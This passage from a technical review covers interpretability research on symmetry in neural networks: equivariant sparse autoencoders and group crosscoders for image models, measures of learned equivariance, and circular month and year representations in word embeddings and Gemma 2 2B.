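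The comparison uses a different similarity measure for each method. For the group crosscoder's map, the measure takes the best match over all the permutations, so it ignores orientation. For the ordinary SAE's map, Gorton used plain cosine similarity, which keeps curves at different angles apart. Some or all of the cleaner separation could therefore come from the measure rather than the features. Gorton had earlier tried a procedure that would have made the comparison fairer. It records how strongly an ordinary SAE's features respond to each transformed picture, then permutes those responses in the same way, but the paper gives no results from it.

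All this evidence is qualitative. Gorton does not report how many features fell into the expected family, and the experiments cover one layer of one network, which researchers had already studied closely.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Photographs of galaxies and microscope images of blood cells have no natural upright position. If a network responds differently to a galaxy at different angles, an ordinary SAE may need a separate feature for the same galaxy shape at each angle. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) proposes separating what is in the picture from its orientation.

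They assume that rotating the input leaves the feature strengths alone and moves the feature directions in a fixed way:

ψ(gx) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) ρ(g)dᵢ

Here ψ(x) is the activation vector for picture x, g is a transformation, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on the transformation but not on the picture. This is equivariance with the extra assumption that a few features account for each activation.

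Erdogan and Lucic train the two parts of their method independently. One is an SAE that should give the same code for every version of a picture. In the simplest of their three training objectives, the SAE receives the activations for a transformed picture, ψ(gx), and has to reconstruct the activations for a chosen "canonical" version, ψ(x). It minimises ‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖², where E is the encoder and D the decoder. The other two objectives train the SAE to reconstruct only canonical activations and add a penalty when a transformed picture gives a different code or a different reconstruction.

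The other part is a matrix M that should map the activations for a picture to those for the same picture rotated by 90°. M² should do the same for 180°, and so on. If the group also contains flips, the method uses a second matrix for them. The method is much more constrained than a group crosscoder, which can learn 32 unrelated blocks for each feature, because the same one or two matrices have to transform all the features.

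Erdogan and Lucic first tried the method on artificial activations with 16 dimensions, built from 8 to 32 known features that obeyed its assumption exactly, so one would expect it to do well. As the number of features grew, equivariant SAEs recovered the known features better than ordinary ones did, although their reconstructions were worse. The choice of canonical version had some effect. When the researchers picked it at random, the average cosine similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, and results varied more between runs.

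The next test used pictures with one of eight simple shapes in each quadrant. Erdogan and Lucic took activations from a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained to compress and rebuild such pictures, and from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In all three, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the activations for transformed pictures.

To measure usefulness, they trained classifiers called probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about a picture, using the SAE's reconstruction of the picture's activations. They built each reconstruction from only a few features, chosen for the question. The ordinary SAEs also trained on rotated pictures, and some had four times as many features as the equivariant ones, enough for a separate copy of each feature at each angle. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that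 are right with the share of true cases that the probe finds. It covers rotations only, with eight active features, eight features kept per question, and the simplest objective for the equivariant SAE.

| What the probe has to detect | Questions | Ordinary SAE | Ordinary SAE, 4× as wide | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shape anywhere, at any angle | 8 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.835 |
| A shape at a given angle | 28 | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.863 |
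| A shape in a given quadrant | 32 | 0.539 | 0.494 | 0.609 |
| A shape in a given quadrant at a given angle | 112 | 0.602 | 0.563 | 0.696 |

Adding flips widened the gap for shapes at a given angle, where the equivariant SAE scored 0.810 and the ordinary one 0.521. An equivariant SAE did best in 79 of the 80 combinations of settings and question types that Erdogan and Lucic report. The exception was detecting a shape in a given quadrant with flips included and 16 features kept, where the wide ordinary SAE scored 0.639 and the best equivariant one 0.599.

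The results on angle and quadrant probably overstate the equivariant SAE's advantage. Its code is meant to exclude how far a picture has been turned, so M needs the number of turns from another source to return the reconstruction to the picture's actual orientation. The researchers knew this number because they had turned the pictures themselves. If they supplied it, as the equations imply, the probe received information that an ordinary SAE has to store in its features. In line with this, probes that used the codes alone did worse on questions that depend on orientation. The first row of the table is therefore the fairest comparison, and it shows a modest gain.

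Erdogan and Lucic also tested a galaxy classifier trained on more than a million images and DinoBloom, a vision transformer trained on over 380,000 images of single blood cells. The probes had to predict 4 types of galaxy and 18 types of cell, none of which depends on orientation. Equivariant SAEs again gave more useful features despite worse reconstructions. But the researchers compare SAEs only with one another, and acknowledge that a probe on the network's original activations often does better than a probe on any SAE.

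### Why better reconstructions can have worse features

Researchers commonly judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, but this measure would be misleading if, on symmetric data, the SAEs that reconstruct better are worse at recovering the true features. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that an ordinary SAE can lower its error by using directions that partly fit many different pictures but match none of the true features. An SAE that must give every version of a picture the same code has fewer opportunities to do this.

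The problem also occurs in data without symmetry. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, the TopK design that Erdogan and Lucic also use, recovered 43%.

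Real activations do not determine the features either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights. Many dictionaries fit the same activations, so the result depends on something besides the data. This is a good reason to add a correct assumption about symmetry, but also a reason to worry, because an incorrect assumption can determine the result just as easily.

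### Whether the method imposes the symmetry

A method that assumes a symmetry may find it even if the network doesn't have it. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues more generally that every SAE design contains assumptions about how concepts are structured, and that these affect which concepts it can recover.

Suppose a group crosscoder is applied to two pictures of the same curve, the second turned by 90° from the first. In any network, even one with random weights, the response to the first picture in block 4 has to equal the response to the second in block 0, because both are responses to the same image. A match after shifting the blocks therefore shows that two features stand for rotated versions of one pattern, but it doesn't show that the network has rotated copies of a neuron. Responses to a straight line also have to match after a 180° turn in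 any network, because the turned line is the same picture. The curve result does depend on the network, since a layer that ignored orientation would give the same response in every block.

The 97% figure for equivariant SAEs has a similar weakness. Rotating an image by 90° only rearranges its pixels, which a matrix can do, so a network that output its input pixels unchanged would score 100% without having learned anything. Erdogan and Lucic compare their matrices with a baseline that leaves the activations unchanged. This comparison shows how far the activations are from being invariant, but not whether training made them equivariant.

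Three controls would help to tell a symmetry in the network from one that the method supplies.

A wrong group can serve as a control. Moving each quadrant of a picture to the next corner without turning it also gives a group of four transformations, but this group makes little sense for galaxies. If an SAE trained to ignore this shuffle did as well as one trained to ignore rotation, the benefit would come from having an extra constraint, not from the right symmetry. A group crosscoder should find few matching features under this group, because photographs seldom contain the same pattern with its quadrants rearranged.

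**A shuffled group.** This control keeps the rotated pictures but shuffles their angles separately for each original picture. The stripes in Gorton's plots should disappear, and M should no longer fit. Shuffling the angles the same way for every picture would not affect how well a group crosscoder trains, because the loss treats the 32 versions as a plain list. Gorton uses the way rotations combine only after training, to permute the blocks. The equivariant SAE's code also depends only on which pictures are versions of one another, so a control for that grouping would have to put pictures of different objects together.

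In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. A common automatic score for how well features can be explained was often similar for random and trained models. But the features differed. In the random models, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words) and didn't become more abstract in later layers. Group crosscoders might likewise find clusters of curves in a random image network because photographs contain curves at many angles.

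Neither Gorton nor Erdogan and Lucic report any of these controls. Gorton's clusters have some independent support, because researchers had already found many of the same families without assuming a group, and the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues put all the curve orientations in one block without any information about rotation. For the galaxies and cells, people chose the labels without reference to the SAE, so the probes do test whether the features are useful. They are a weaker test of whether the features belong to the network, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose weights stayed partly random, or close to their random starting values, scored 0.69 on a set of probing tasks for language models, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

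The untrained-network control is practical, and a method can pass it. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE variant that looks for features that make a layer's computation simple, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. These dependencies were always substantially sparser in trained language models than in the same models with random weights, and the method's improvement over ordinary SAEs was much larger in the trained models.

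## How far image models learn a symmetry that their data show only in part

A symmetry can predict a network's features only if the network at least roughly respects it. The networks trained on modular addition met this condition because they got nearly every sum right, and correct sums obey the symmetry exactly. An image classifier can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail on objects lying on their side, since few photographs show objects in that position. So researchers have to measure how equivariant an image model is before they use symmetry to explain it.

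### Measuring learned equivariance

Equivariance means that f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where g transforms the picture x and ρ(g) is the corresponding change in the network's result. We don't know what ρ(g) should be for activations in the middle of the network, but we usually do for a final output. For example, a label should stay the same when the picture turns, and an outline should turn with the picture.

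In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi fitted ρ(g) as a map from a layer's activations for pictures to its activations for transformed copies of them. The matrix M in Erdogan and Lucic's equivariant SAEs is a recent version of this idea. Both methods would find such a map even for a network that only copied its input pixels.

In 2022 Gruver and colleagues instead assumed a form for ρ(g) and looked at very small transformations. Turn the picture by a small angle t, apply the network, and turn the output back by t. If the network is equivariant, the result doesn't depend on t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes at t = 0:

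Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(−t) f(g_t x)] at t = 0

A class score shouldn't change when the picture is transformed, so ρ leaves it unchanged. If turning a photograph by one degree lowers the score for "cat" from 0.90 to 0.88, the Lie derivative is about −0.02 per degree. The local equivariance error summarises the size of this derivative over many pictures. The chain rule also splits the total derivative among layers, with each layer contributing its own Lie derivative multiplied by the sensitivity of the later layers to it. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) describes this split for audio networks.

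Assuming a particular ρ(g) for a hidden layer is risky. For example, suppose a filter measures how brightness changes from left to right. Rotating the image by 180° rotates the filter's response and flips its sign. The filter is equivariant to 180° rotations, but a researcher who assumes the response only rotates will measure a large error.

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) use centered kernel alignment (CKA), so they don't have to choose or fit ρ(g). They subtract the average activation, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of pictures, and do the same for the rotated copies. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of dot products. If rotating the pictures only rotates or reflects the cloud of activations, the dot products don't change and CKA equals 1. A CKA below 1 rules out equivariance of that kind, but a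 CKA of 1 on a sample of pictures doesn't prove it.

They compared the measures on networks that process point clouds, including one that is equivariant by design. Lower values should mean a more equivariant network.

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotated copies | 0.641 | 0.042 |
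| Ordinary, untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The local equivariance error ranks the provably equivariant network last, because its features don't transform in the assumed way. It ranks the untrained network first, because that network's output hardly depends on its input and so hardly changes when the input rotates. For class scores the right ρ is known, so the error wouldn't penalize an equivariant network in this way, but it could still favor a network whose output hardly depends on its input.

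Schlesinger and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and other standard designs on small image datasets such as CIFAR-10, with ten random starts each. (A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats them much as a language model treats words.) Adding rotated copies to the training data raised CKA in the last layer on most tasks, but not on colouring in grey pictures, probably because that task depends more on texture than on position. The models were trained from scratch on little data, so the result may not carry over to large pretrained transformers.

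Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, studied how pretrained vision networks respond to changes of hue rather than rotations. As the hue of a rendered shape moves around the colour wheel, the activations trace a loop. The first two Fourier harmonics contained 84–88% of the loop's energy, and different shapes used nearly the same planes. Under a single protocol, however, these harmonics contained 97.6% of the energy in an untrained network and 86.8% in a trained one. Much of the loop's simplicity therefore comes from the input and the architecture, and training reduced it, which weakens the loop as evidence for the geometry hypothesis. Sun also found that a random orthogonal matrix could score higher than a correctly fitted one on a geometric measure of hue rotation and yet ruin the network's later behaviour.

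### How subsampling breaks equivariance

Image models repeatedly shrink their activation maps, for example by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block of neighbouring pixels. This can break mirror symmetry when the blocks leave some pixels out. Pooling the row 7, 1, 2, 3, 9 in blocks of two from the left gives 7 and 3, and leaves out the last pixel. The mirrored row 9, 3, 2, 1, 7 gives 9 and 2, whereas an equivariant operation would give 3 and 7, the mirror image of the first result. With a sixth pixel, no pixel is left out and the symmetry holds. The row 7, 1, 2, 3, 9, 4 gives 7, 3, 9, and its mirror image gives 9, 3, 7.

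Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, work out the general rule. If a window k pixels wide moves s pixels at a time across a picture i pixels wide, exact equivariance to quarter turns requires

(i − k) mod s = 0

Some networks have an architecture that is supposed to guarantee that quarter turns of a picture make no difference. The guarantee holds only if the last window ends exactly at the picture's far edge. In a test with a window of 3 pixels and steps of 2, such a network learned to distinguish perfectly between a 32-pixel-wide picture and its rotated copy. It couldn't do so at all with a 33-pixel-wide picture, where the last window does end at the edge.

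Ordinary training can also make a nearly equivariant network less equivariant, so the architecture alone does not guarantee that the trained network will be nearly equivariant. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a rotation-equivariant version of ResNet18, a standard classifier, on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. The equivariance error in the network's last stage rose during training and ended higher than it had been with random weights. The last-stage error also rose on microscope images of tissue, which have no natural orientation, so the upright orientation of ImageNet photographs does not fully explain the increase.

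Subsampling does further damage even when the windows fit. Keeping every second pixel of the fine stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, but shifting the stripes by one pixel first gives 1, 1, 1. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new grid turns into a false coarse pattern. It is one reason convolutional networks are not exactly equivariant even to shifts. Blurring before subsampling helps because it turns both versions of the stripes an even grey. Schlesinger and colleagues found that subsampling without blurring raised a layer's equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, while blurring first reduced the error to 0.153. CKA did not detect this damage, so a layer can have a high CKA despite a good deal of aliasing.

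### Classes shown in only some poses

Photographs show pebbles at every angle but sofas almost always upright. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ask whether a network can apply what it learns about rotation from objects like pebbles to objects like sofas.

Perin and Deny used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and rotated every digit to N equally spaced angles. They left the upright pose of one class, say the 5s, out of training, kept every pose of the other nine classes, and tested whether the network recognised upright 5s. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. With eight angles, all three did about as well on new pictures in familiar poses as on their training pictures, but considerably worse on the missing pose. More than 1,000 passes through the data did not help,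 so there was no grokking. The networks improved as more angles were added, and with enough angles they recognised the missing pose.

To explain this, Perin and Deny use a theory of extremely wide networks. In such networks, the architecture fixes a measure of similarity between pictures before training starts, so training can't make the network treat a 5 and its rotated copy as more alike than it did at the start. The network predicts a new picture's label from the labels of the training pictures, weighted according to these similarities.

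In the simplest case, two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each have one picture in each of N poses. Suppose the 2N pictures form a ring in which the classes alternate, and the similarity of two pictures depends only on the number of steps between them. Rotating the ring then leaves the matrix of similarities, K, unchanged, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes. The vector of labels, y = (+1, −1, +1, −1, …), is the mode with the highest frequency.

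Now remove one picture and predict its label from the others. By a standard identity for this kind of regression, the size of the error is the picture's entry in K⁻¹y, ignoring its sign, divided by its diagonal entry in K⁻¹. Since y is an eigenvector, this simplifies to Perin and Deny's formula:

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

Here λ_N is the eigenvalue of the alternating mode, and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of the inverse eigenvalues over all modes. If ε is below 1, the prediction has the right sign and the network classifies the picture correctly.

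Suppose there are two classes, each with an upright picture and its upside-down copy. Each picture has similarity 1 with itself, a with the other picture in its class, and b with both pictures in the other class. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and 1 + a − 2b.

| Similarity to own class, a | Similarity to other class, b | Eigenvalues | Error ε | Prediction |
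|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 1.82 | wrong |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.82 | right |

The first row is realistic for digits. Perin and Deny remark that an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. In both rows the training data contain the other class in both poses, but the first prediction is still wrong. Under the formula, the network can't learn what rotation does from one class and apply it to the other.

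The network can still generalise if the classes are far apart, which raises λ_N, or if the poses are so closely spaced that the missing picture looks much like its neighbours, which raises ⟨λ⁻¹⟩. In both cases, the network is interpolating between similar pictures.

Real digits don't form an evenly spaced ring, so Perin and Deny force the table of similarities into the required form by averaging along its diagonals. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this in advance. The formula still tracked errors well for fully connected networks with one and five hidden layers, an ordinary trained network of finite width, and a convolutional network whose last layer is fully connected. For ten classes with 13 examples each, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles roughly as a trained network's did, without a sudden jump.

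The theory worked less well for a convolutional network that averages over all positions before its final decision. The network's errors on rotated digits were remarkably low, though not zero. Perin and Deny have no full explanation but suspect that rotated copies of a digit share small local patterns. The same network is exactly invariant to shifts by design, and the theory correctly predicts zero error for them. Replacing the final average with a fully connected layer removes the guarantee of shift invariance, even though the earlier layers are still convolutional.

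Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture lacks is stronger than the evidence allows. Their theory keeps the similarities fixed, but many real networks develop new features during training, and they say they can't rule out that such networks, or networks trained on larger datasets, could learn these symmetries. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition learned to answer sums that were not in its training data, after training had rebuilt its embedding out of a few circles.

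Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, also found more generalisation, in small transformers that classify 3D objects from point clouds. They trained the models on rotations, shifts and changes of size within a limited range, and the learned invariance extended to larger transformations. Stretching and shearing, which change angles, were much harder to learn, even with many examples.

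The architecture seems to help here. Attention computes a score xᵢᵀBxⱼ for each pair of points, where B is a learned matrix. Rotating the whole cloud doesn't change the dot products between points, so if B is a multiple of the identity, the scores don't change either. This doesn't carry over to an image transformer, because rotating a picture moves its contents from one patch to another. The training data also included transformed examples of every class, which made this test easier than recognising a class in a pose that the training data showed only for other classes.

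There is good reason to expect an image model to learn rotated copies of a feature when its data show that feature at closely spaced angles. The rotated edge and curve detectors in InceptionV1 are consistent with this.

### From an equivariant network to equivariant layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that if a network from a broad class is exactly equivariant from end to end, some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant too. Computing that function therefore doesn't require some layers to break the symmetry and later ones to repair it.

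Shahverdi and colleagues' main assumption is identifiability, which means that two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons in a layer. They need only a weak version, which allows for inactive or duplicate neurons.

The proof is short enough to sketch:

1. Take a transformation g of the input, such as mirroring. Build it into the first layer by mirroring that layer's weights, and build the reverse of its effect on the output into the last layer.
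2. The new weights compute the same function as the old ones, because the network is equivariant.
3. By identifiability, the new weights must then be the old ones with, say, the hidden neurons in a different order. This reordering is how g acts on the hidden layer.
4. Each g gives exactly one reordering, so the reorderings combine as the transformations do, and every layer is equivariant with respect to them.

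For a classifier that ignores mirroring, the theorem implies that each neuron in the first layer is either mirror-symmetric itself or has a mirrored partner that later layers use in the same way. The theorem allows a layer made up entirely of either kind, so it gives less detail than the irreps did for group tasks.

Researchers have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions, including tanh. The problem is still open for deep networks with ReLU neurons and for those with the usual softmax attention. One obstacle is that ReLU satisfies σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons with opposite signs can pass a value through unchanged. GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, has the same property. The theory also leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The proofs therefore don't cover InceptionV1 or standard vision transformers.

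Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a penalty for violating mirror symmetry added halfway through training. With tanh, the first-layer filters were mostly symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with the sign reversed. With GELU, many filters had a copy that was sign-reversed but not mirrored, as one would expect if the network was bypassing the nonlinearity. In a layer with eight attention heads, mirroring the picture roughly mirrored most heads' attention patterns and made two heads swap roles. Because the penalty directly encouraged symmetry, these examples show how a network can encode a symmetry but don't establish how often ordinary training produces one.

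Exact equivariance is a strong assumption for a trained classifier, because every score, not just the winning label, must respond correctly to every transformation of every possible input. Subsampling and missing poses both make this less likely. Rotating a picture by 10° also blends neighbouring pixels and loses the corners, so even the input transformation is only approximately a rotation. A classifier might nearly satisfy the equation, but the theorem covers only exact equality. Two networks that compute almost the same function can have quite different weights, so one can't assume that nearly equivariant networks have nearly equivariant layers.

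Engineers can build the exact symmetry into a network without losing accuracy. *Quick ViTs* (2025) studies vision transformers that respect the eight rotations and reflections of a square. It reports that a large invariant model matched an ordinary one trained by the same recipe on standard classification and segmentation tasks, with 61% of the computation. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the first equivariant layer with an unconstrained one that could have learned to be equivariant. The results suggest the built-in version was more accurate. Rotation symmetry is therefore compatible with these tasks, and its absence from ordinary networks is more likely a result of how they learn.

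### Symmetric average kernels

A weaker kind of symmetry does appear in the weights of ordinary convolutional networks. Engineers call the window of weights between two neurons a kernel, and it is often 3 by 3. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, average all the kernels in a layer into one and compare it with its seven rotated and mirrored versions:

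S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖

Here K̂ is the average kernel scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the seven transformations T. A perfectly symmetric kernel scores 1. In several standard networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and a collection of scenes, the average kernels of most inner layers were highly symmetric. The same network with random weights did not show this pattern, so the symmetry comes from training.

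Individual kernels usually favour a direction, and averaging them hides this. A complete ring of rotated edge detectors would average to a symmetric kernel, but so would unrelated kernels whose directional biases happened to cancel. A symmetric average is therefore consistent with families of rotated features but doesn't establish that the network has them.

The first layer is less symmetric than the rest, and symmetry also depends on the task. A network trained to count heads had much less symmetric kernels, while one trained to read house numbers had high symmetry in most layers. These results are evidence against Alsallakh and colleagues' suggestion that symmetric kernels help when rotating a picture leaves its label unchanged. Rotation turns a 6 into a 9 but doesn't change the number of heads in a photograph.

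The sharpest exceptions come from subsampling. In ResNet18, symmetry drops suddenly at the layers that subsample by moving their kernels two pixels at a time. A border of zeros surrounds each activation map, and a 3-by-3 kernel moving in steps of two reaches this border on all sides only if the map's width is odd. Training pictures are usually 224 pixels wide, so the kernels meet the zeros only at the top and left, and training compensates by making the weights lopsided. Training on pictures 225 pixels wide reduces the asymmetry, as does treating the border differently. Alsallakh and colleagues tested a different border treatment in a network that labels every pixel of a picture. Its labels for mirrored pictures then matched the mirror image of its labels for the originals at 93.6% of pixels, up from 91.4%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

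## Months, years and places in language models

Language models represent the months in a circle, in calendar order, even though nobody trains them to add months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so moving both forward by the same amount changes that frequency little. For example, January and February appear near each other about as often as November and December.

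### What word embeddings learn

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings, which are much simpler than modern language models. An embedding model gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context, and learns only from which words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P_i the probability of word i. If words appeared independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from this:

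M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as that, and −0.67 if half as often. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

The best-known embedding algorithm, word2vec, pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes apart those of unrelated words. Karkada and three co-authors showed in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) that one can replace its loss with a simpler approximation and get very similar training and results. Training then amounts to minimising

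‖WWᵀ − M*‖²

where row i of W is the vector of word i. The dot product of two words' vectors should therefore come as close as possible to their entry in M*.

The solution depends on the eigenvectors of M*, which are patterns of values over the words that M* only rescales. Each eigenvector's scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Leaving an eigenvector out adds the square of its eigenvalue to the error, so a model with d dimensions has the smallest error when it keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's value in one of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Finding the eigenvectors of a large matrix usually takes a computer, but we can write them down if the matrix has enough symmetry.

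### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose n words are equally spaced around a circle, and M*_ij depends only on the distance between words i and j. The function C that maps this distance to M*_ij is called the kernel (different from the kernels in image networks, which are weight windows).

Take the pattern whose value at word i is cos(θi), with θ = 360° · k/n, so that it completes k cycles around the circle. Multiplying by M* replaces each value with a sum over all the words, weighted by the kernel. The two words at distance a from word i contribute C(a) times cos(θ(i + a)) + cos(θ(i − a)), which equals 2 cos(θa) cos(θi). Every term is a multiple of cos(θi), so the pattern is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is

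λ_k = C(0) + 2C(1) cos θ + 2C(2) cos 2θ + …

If n is even, one word lies directly opposite, and its term counts once instead of twice. The sine of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvectors are therefore Fourier modes, as expected from the irreps of a cyclic group. The formula also gives their sizes, whereas nobody could predict which frequencies a network trained on modular addition would use.

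Suppose the name of each of the four seasons appears near itself three times as often as expected by chance, near a neighbouring season's name 22% more often, and near the opposite season's name a third less often. The kernel is then 1 at distance 0, 0.2 at distance 1 and −0.4 at distance 2.

| M* | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
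| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The constant pattern has eigenvalue 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.0. The cosine and sine that go around once each have eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 has eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Researchers usually centre the vectors by subtracting their average, which removes the constant pattern. A cosine and sine pair gives a circle of radius √(2λ/n), here √0.7 or about 0.84. The alternating pattern adds √(λ/n), or about 0.22, with alternating signs:

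- winter (0.84, 0, 0.22)
- spring (0, 0.84, −0.22)
- summer (−0.84, 0, 0.22)
- autumn (0, −0.84, −0.22)

The seasons lie in order around a circle, with winter and summer slightly above its plane and spring and autumn slightly below. As a check, the dot product of winter and summer is −0.70 + 0.05 = −0.65, which equals the −0.4 in the table minus the 0.25 that centring subtracts from every entry.

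The symmetry doesn't guarantee a ring. Each of the following kernels treats all four seasons alike:

| Kernel at distances 0, 1, 2 | Eigenvalue of the circle (twice) | Eigenvalue of the alternating pattern | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | A slightly bent ring |
| 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | All four equally far apart |
| 1, −0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Opposite seasons closer than neighbours |

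Symmetry determines which modes are possible, and the kernel ranks them. The ring dominates only in the first row, where co-occurrence declines with distance. This allows a rival explanation, that the smooth decline matters more than the symmetry.

### Months in Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues measured M* for the 25,000 most frequent words in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. For months, co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance in the calendar. Their formula for the kernel includes more than the shortest distance between two months, because a mention of April may be connected to the January before it or the January after.

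The fit was poor only on the diagonal, where a month appears near itself. This matters little because raising C(0) adds the same amount to every eigenvalue without changing their order.

With an exponential kernel, eigenvalues fall as frequency rises, so the largest circle is the one that goes around once a year. But by the same formula, the circle that goes around twice a year has at least half that radius, no matter how fast the kernel declines. In three dimensions, the months therefore lie on a strongly bent ring, like the edge of a Pringle crisp. The third coordinate rises and falls twice a year, as the alternating pattern did for the seasons.

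The months in the Wikipedia embeddings had the predicted shape. Karkada and colleagues then treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates also traced the predicted curves. They computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M* instead of running word2vec. The comparison therefore tests whether the Wikipedia table is symmetric enough for the formulas to work. It relies on the 2025 paper's claim that training would give the same vectors.

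In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the derivation to other groups and check it numerically for months, using a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry of the month table with the average for its distance. These averages explained 87% of the variance in the original entries (R² = 0.87). They then compared the theory with the embeddings' first four principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The average cosine similarity per month was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. Successive months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66° apart on the second, where exact symmetry would give 30° and 60°.

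Karkada and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activations at the last token. The months again formed a circle in calendar order, and the table of their dot products looked much like the one for word embeddings.

### Years and states

Years don't wrap around, so they need a different calculation. Karkada and colleagues place them on a line from −1 to 1 and again assume an exponential kernel, exp(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means a slower decline. With this kernel, the eigenvectors satisfy the same kind of equation as a vibrating string. The solutions are still sines and cosines, but the conditions at the two ends determine which frequencies fit, and these are not whole numbers. A mode with wavenumber k has an eigenvalue of

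λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

so slow waves are again the largest. With σ = 1, for example, the first three modes complete 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last, with eigenvalues of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08.

The first mode rises over most of the range, and the second makes a single hump. Plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe. Any two modes trace a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The faster modes bend the line of years again in further dimensions, and these bends look like ripples in three-dimensional plots. A curve or surface like this, along which one concept varies continuously, is called a representation manifold.

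The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted Lissajous curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. Many articles describe the events of those years, so 1943 is not interchangeable with 1893 and the symmetry fails there, as one would expect. Gemma 2 2B also arranged the years along an open curve, but years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. The theory does not predict this extra pattern, which arises because the model processes numbers one digit at a time.

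Places need two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues took the 48 contiguous US states and assumed that the co-occurrence of two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres. Because the states are not on a regular grid, they computed the eigenvectors numerically. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly across the map. The representations of state names had similar patterns in word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B, and in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns a piece of text into a single vector.

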